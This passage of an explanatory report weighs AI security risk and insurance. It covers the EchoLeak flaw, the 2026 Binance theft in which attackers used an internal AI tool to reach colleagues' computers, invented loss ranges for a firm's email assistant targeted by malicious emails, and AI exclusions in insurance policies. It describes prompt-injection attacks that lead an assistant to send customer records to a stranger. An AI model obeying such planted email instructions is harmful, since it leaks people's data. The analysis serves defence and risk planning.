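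The CVE entry rates how bad the flaw was, not how many companies lost data through it. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of ten, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, scored it 7.5, or high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that both records describe the same leak, which an attacker could cause over a network without a password or any help from the user.

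### The AI tool in the Binance theft

The Binance theft is the reverse of EchoLeak, because the loss is certain and the role of AI is in dispute. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), the FBI blamed a North Korean group and North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, sets out Binance's own account:

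- In June, an engineer on the team that runs the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- In September, a second engineer went through a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malware.
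- On October 20, the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to get into the computers of two colleagues on the wallet team.
- On October 29, they used credentials stolen from one of those colleagues to run a script that emptied the wallets.

The day after the theft, before Binance had explained anything, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported a warning about a coming wave of AI hacking. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reported that experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. If they did so in this theft, that part of it was an attack that used AI.

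After Binance published its account, Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributed the theft to staff who let AI write their software. The first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but the malware was in Homebrew, which programmers use for many purposes, and Binance caught that infection. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, opens by saying that the attackers used the internal AI tool to take control of the wallets, but later writes that the tool helped them control two developers' systems and that they attacked the wallets nine days later with stolen credentials.

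Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives the tool a smaller role. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argues that every other step was classic hacking and that "none of it required a model". Segal considers it new that the attackers turned the victim's own AI against it, a possibility that no large incident on the public record had raised before.

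Segal's reading best fits Binance's sequence of events. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer before they reached the AI tool, and they still needed stolen credentials afterward. But the tool helped them move from one engineer to two others, and Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The sequence alone doesn't show whether the attackers tricked a model or used permissions the tool already had. The difference matters to a buyer because a more resistant model might have helped in the first case, but only tighter permissions would have helped in the second.

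Depending on how an analyst classifies it, this one event could outweigh everything else in a database. If a database held 99 hypothetical attacks on AI systems that cost $50,000 each, adding Binance as the hundredth would raise the average loss from $50,000 to about $63 million. The size of the loss is also debatable, because Binance had got about $2.85 billion of the assets frozen by early November.

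### A loss estimate for the stranger's email

The boiler company can still estimate its own loss if it admits how little it knows. The ranges below are invented, and they are in dollars because most published evidence on AI insurance is American. A "serious attack" here means an email from someone who has prepared to attack this kind of assistant.

| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
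| Serious attacks per year | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that one succeeds | 0.5% | 30% | 60 |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $5 million | 100 |
| Expected yearly loss | $250 | $150 million | 600,000 |

The lowest and highest figures in the bottom row each require all three quantities to be at their extremes at once, which is unlikely. Suppose the three are independent and each is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 attacks a year is as likely as 10 to 100. The median loss is then about $194,000 a year, and there is a 90% chance that the loss is between about $4,800 and $7.7 million. The average is higher, at $1.7 million, because a few combinations produce very large losses.

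Assuming independence is probably too optimistic. An attacker who finds an email that works will send more of them, and a company with more valuable records attracts more capable attackers.

The next table shows what would happen if the company could narrow each range. These figures are invented too.

| What the company learns or changes | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $250 | $150 million | 600,000 |
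| Attacks succeed exactly 2% of the time | $1,000 | $10 million | 10,000 |
| It faces 10 to 30 serious attacks a year | $2,500 | $45 million | 18,000 |
| Each success costs $50,000 to $200,000 | $250 | $6 million | 24,000 |
| All three | $10,000 | $120,000 | 12 |

An exact success rate would narrow the estimated yearly loss more than either of the other single changes, but nobody can get one, because tests are finite and attackers adapt. A good test of the company's own assistant might narrow the chance of success to between 1% and 10%, which would still leave a yearly loss of anywhere from $500 to $50 million. An exact figure for either the number of attacks or the loss per success would cut the spread by a factor of 100, compared with 60 for an exact success rate. Of these three inputs, vendors' system cards cover only the success rate.

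A better model lowers the estimated loss, but the range stays proportionally just as wide. If a new model made every attack ten times less likely to work, the estimate would run from $25 to $15,000,000. The company would also have to show that an improvement on a benchmark carries over to its own inbox. And if it trusts the new model enough to let it issue refunds, each successful attack would cause a larger loss, which may cancel the gain.

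The number of attacks is hard to measure because a company can count only the ones it recognises. It could search old emails for hidden text, have someone read a random sample, and compare findings with similar firms. Few companies publish such counts. Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, so the theft was one success in 58 known attempts, or 1.7%. That figure comes from one very attractive target and mostly concerns ordinary hacking, so the boiler company shouldn't use it in its own estimate.

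The range for the loss per successful attack is the easiest to narrow, because the company can change that loss as well as measure it. For instance, the company could cap what an attacker takes overnight by setting a limit of 20 records an hour. It would then add the costs of notifying people, legal advice and lost business to its estimate.

### Exclusions and special policies

Many insurers responded to the same uncertainty by declining to cover the risk. American businesses usually hold a commercial general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as libel. ISO, a part of Verisk that writes standard wording for these policies, made three generative AI exclusions available to insurers in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.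 The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising from generative AI. The other two remove only parts of that cover.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had all filed by April to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of AI exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing allows an insurer to use a clause but doesn't show how many customers' policies include it, so the count may not support the headline's claim about thousands of policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July, thought nobody would know how widely insurers used the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

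The exclusions have since spread to errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, as *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in selling broad cover, but his concern is fair, because when software of every kind contains some AI, it is hard to say which losses "arise from" it.

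The theft of customer records would more naturally be a claim on the boiler company's cyber policy. But most insurers' policies don't mention AI at all, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, which could lead to disputed claims. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) describes insurers asking whether an autonomous AI system fits their definition of an attacker, and who is liable for what it does. If a policy covers "unauthorised access", the insurer could also argue that the stranger who sent the email never had access, and that the company's own assistant sent the records out with valid permissions. The company should ask its insurer about this exact case and get the answer in writing.

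A few firms are instead selling cover specifically for AI. One of them, AIUC, has raised $40 million for an insurance-backed standard on the security and reliability of AI agents. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes an underwriter that prices the risk of jailbreaks, data leaks and false answers. A customer therefore has to meet a standard as well as pay. Such cover is still hard to find through ordinary channels. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that no "admitted" product, meaning one from an insurer licensed in the customer's state, replaced the cover that the exclusions had removed.

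### What a premium reveals

Neely, an adviser on AI governance, argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because pricing failures disciplines the use of AI faster than any framework document. Insurers do have an incentive to estimate the risk accurately, since an insurer that underestimates it loses money, while a vendor or an auditor may not.

An insurance premium is a poor measure of risk. Suppose an insurer charges $20,000 a year for a policy that pays up to $1 million, and expects to spend 60% of the premium on claims. Its expected payout is $12,000 a year, which could reflect a 1.2% chance of a $1 million claim or a 12% chance of a $100,000 claim. The premium also doesn't reflect losses above $1 million or losses the policy excludes. And an insurer with few past claims has to add a large margin for uncertainty, or may charge too little for a while to win customers.

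An exclusion is even harder to interpret, because it may mean that the insurer expects heavy losses or only that it cannot estimate them.

Comparing one insurer's prices for different setups could be more informative. The boiler company could ask for two quotes, one for an assistant that can search every customer record and another for one that sees only the sender's. If the second quote is much lower, the insurer believes that permissions matter, and the difference shows how much. If the quotes are the same, the insurer probably hasn't looked at how the assistant works, so its premium is weak evidence of the assistant's security.

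### Deciding with a wide range

An estimate is worth writing down even when the range is as wide as $250 to $150 million. The company has to decide what the assistant may do with or without one, and if the estimate isn't written down, nobody can check the assumptions behind the decision. Some people would still refuse to give so wide a range, and they are right that a made-up number can be used to justify a decision somebody has already made.

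Even a very wide estimate can be enough to make some decisions. Suppose having a clerk approve outgoing messages would cost $40,000 a year and prevent 80% of the loss. The approval step pays for itself if the expected annual loss is above $50,000. With the invented ranges and the even spread, there is about a 72% chance that it is, and the average loss of $1.7 million is far above that threshold.

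The order in which the company chooses safeguards also matters. A monitoring service that costs $200,000 a year and halves the loss is worth buying when the average loss is $1.7 million a year. If the company first restricts which records the assistant can open, so that each successful attack costs between $50,000 and $200,000, the average falls to about $168,000 a year with the same model and the same attackers. The clerk is still worth paying for, but the monitoring service would save only about $84,000 a year, less than its price.

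A company that one bad year could ruin needs to consider more than its average loss. If a single $5 million theft would close the boiler company, it should either restrict the assistant's permissions, even if it thinks such a theft very unlikely, or find an insurer that will agree in writing to cover the loss.
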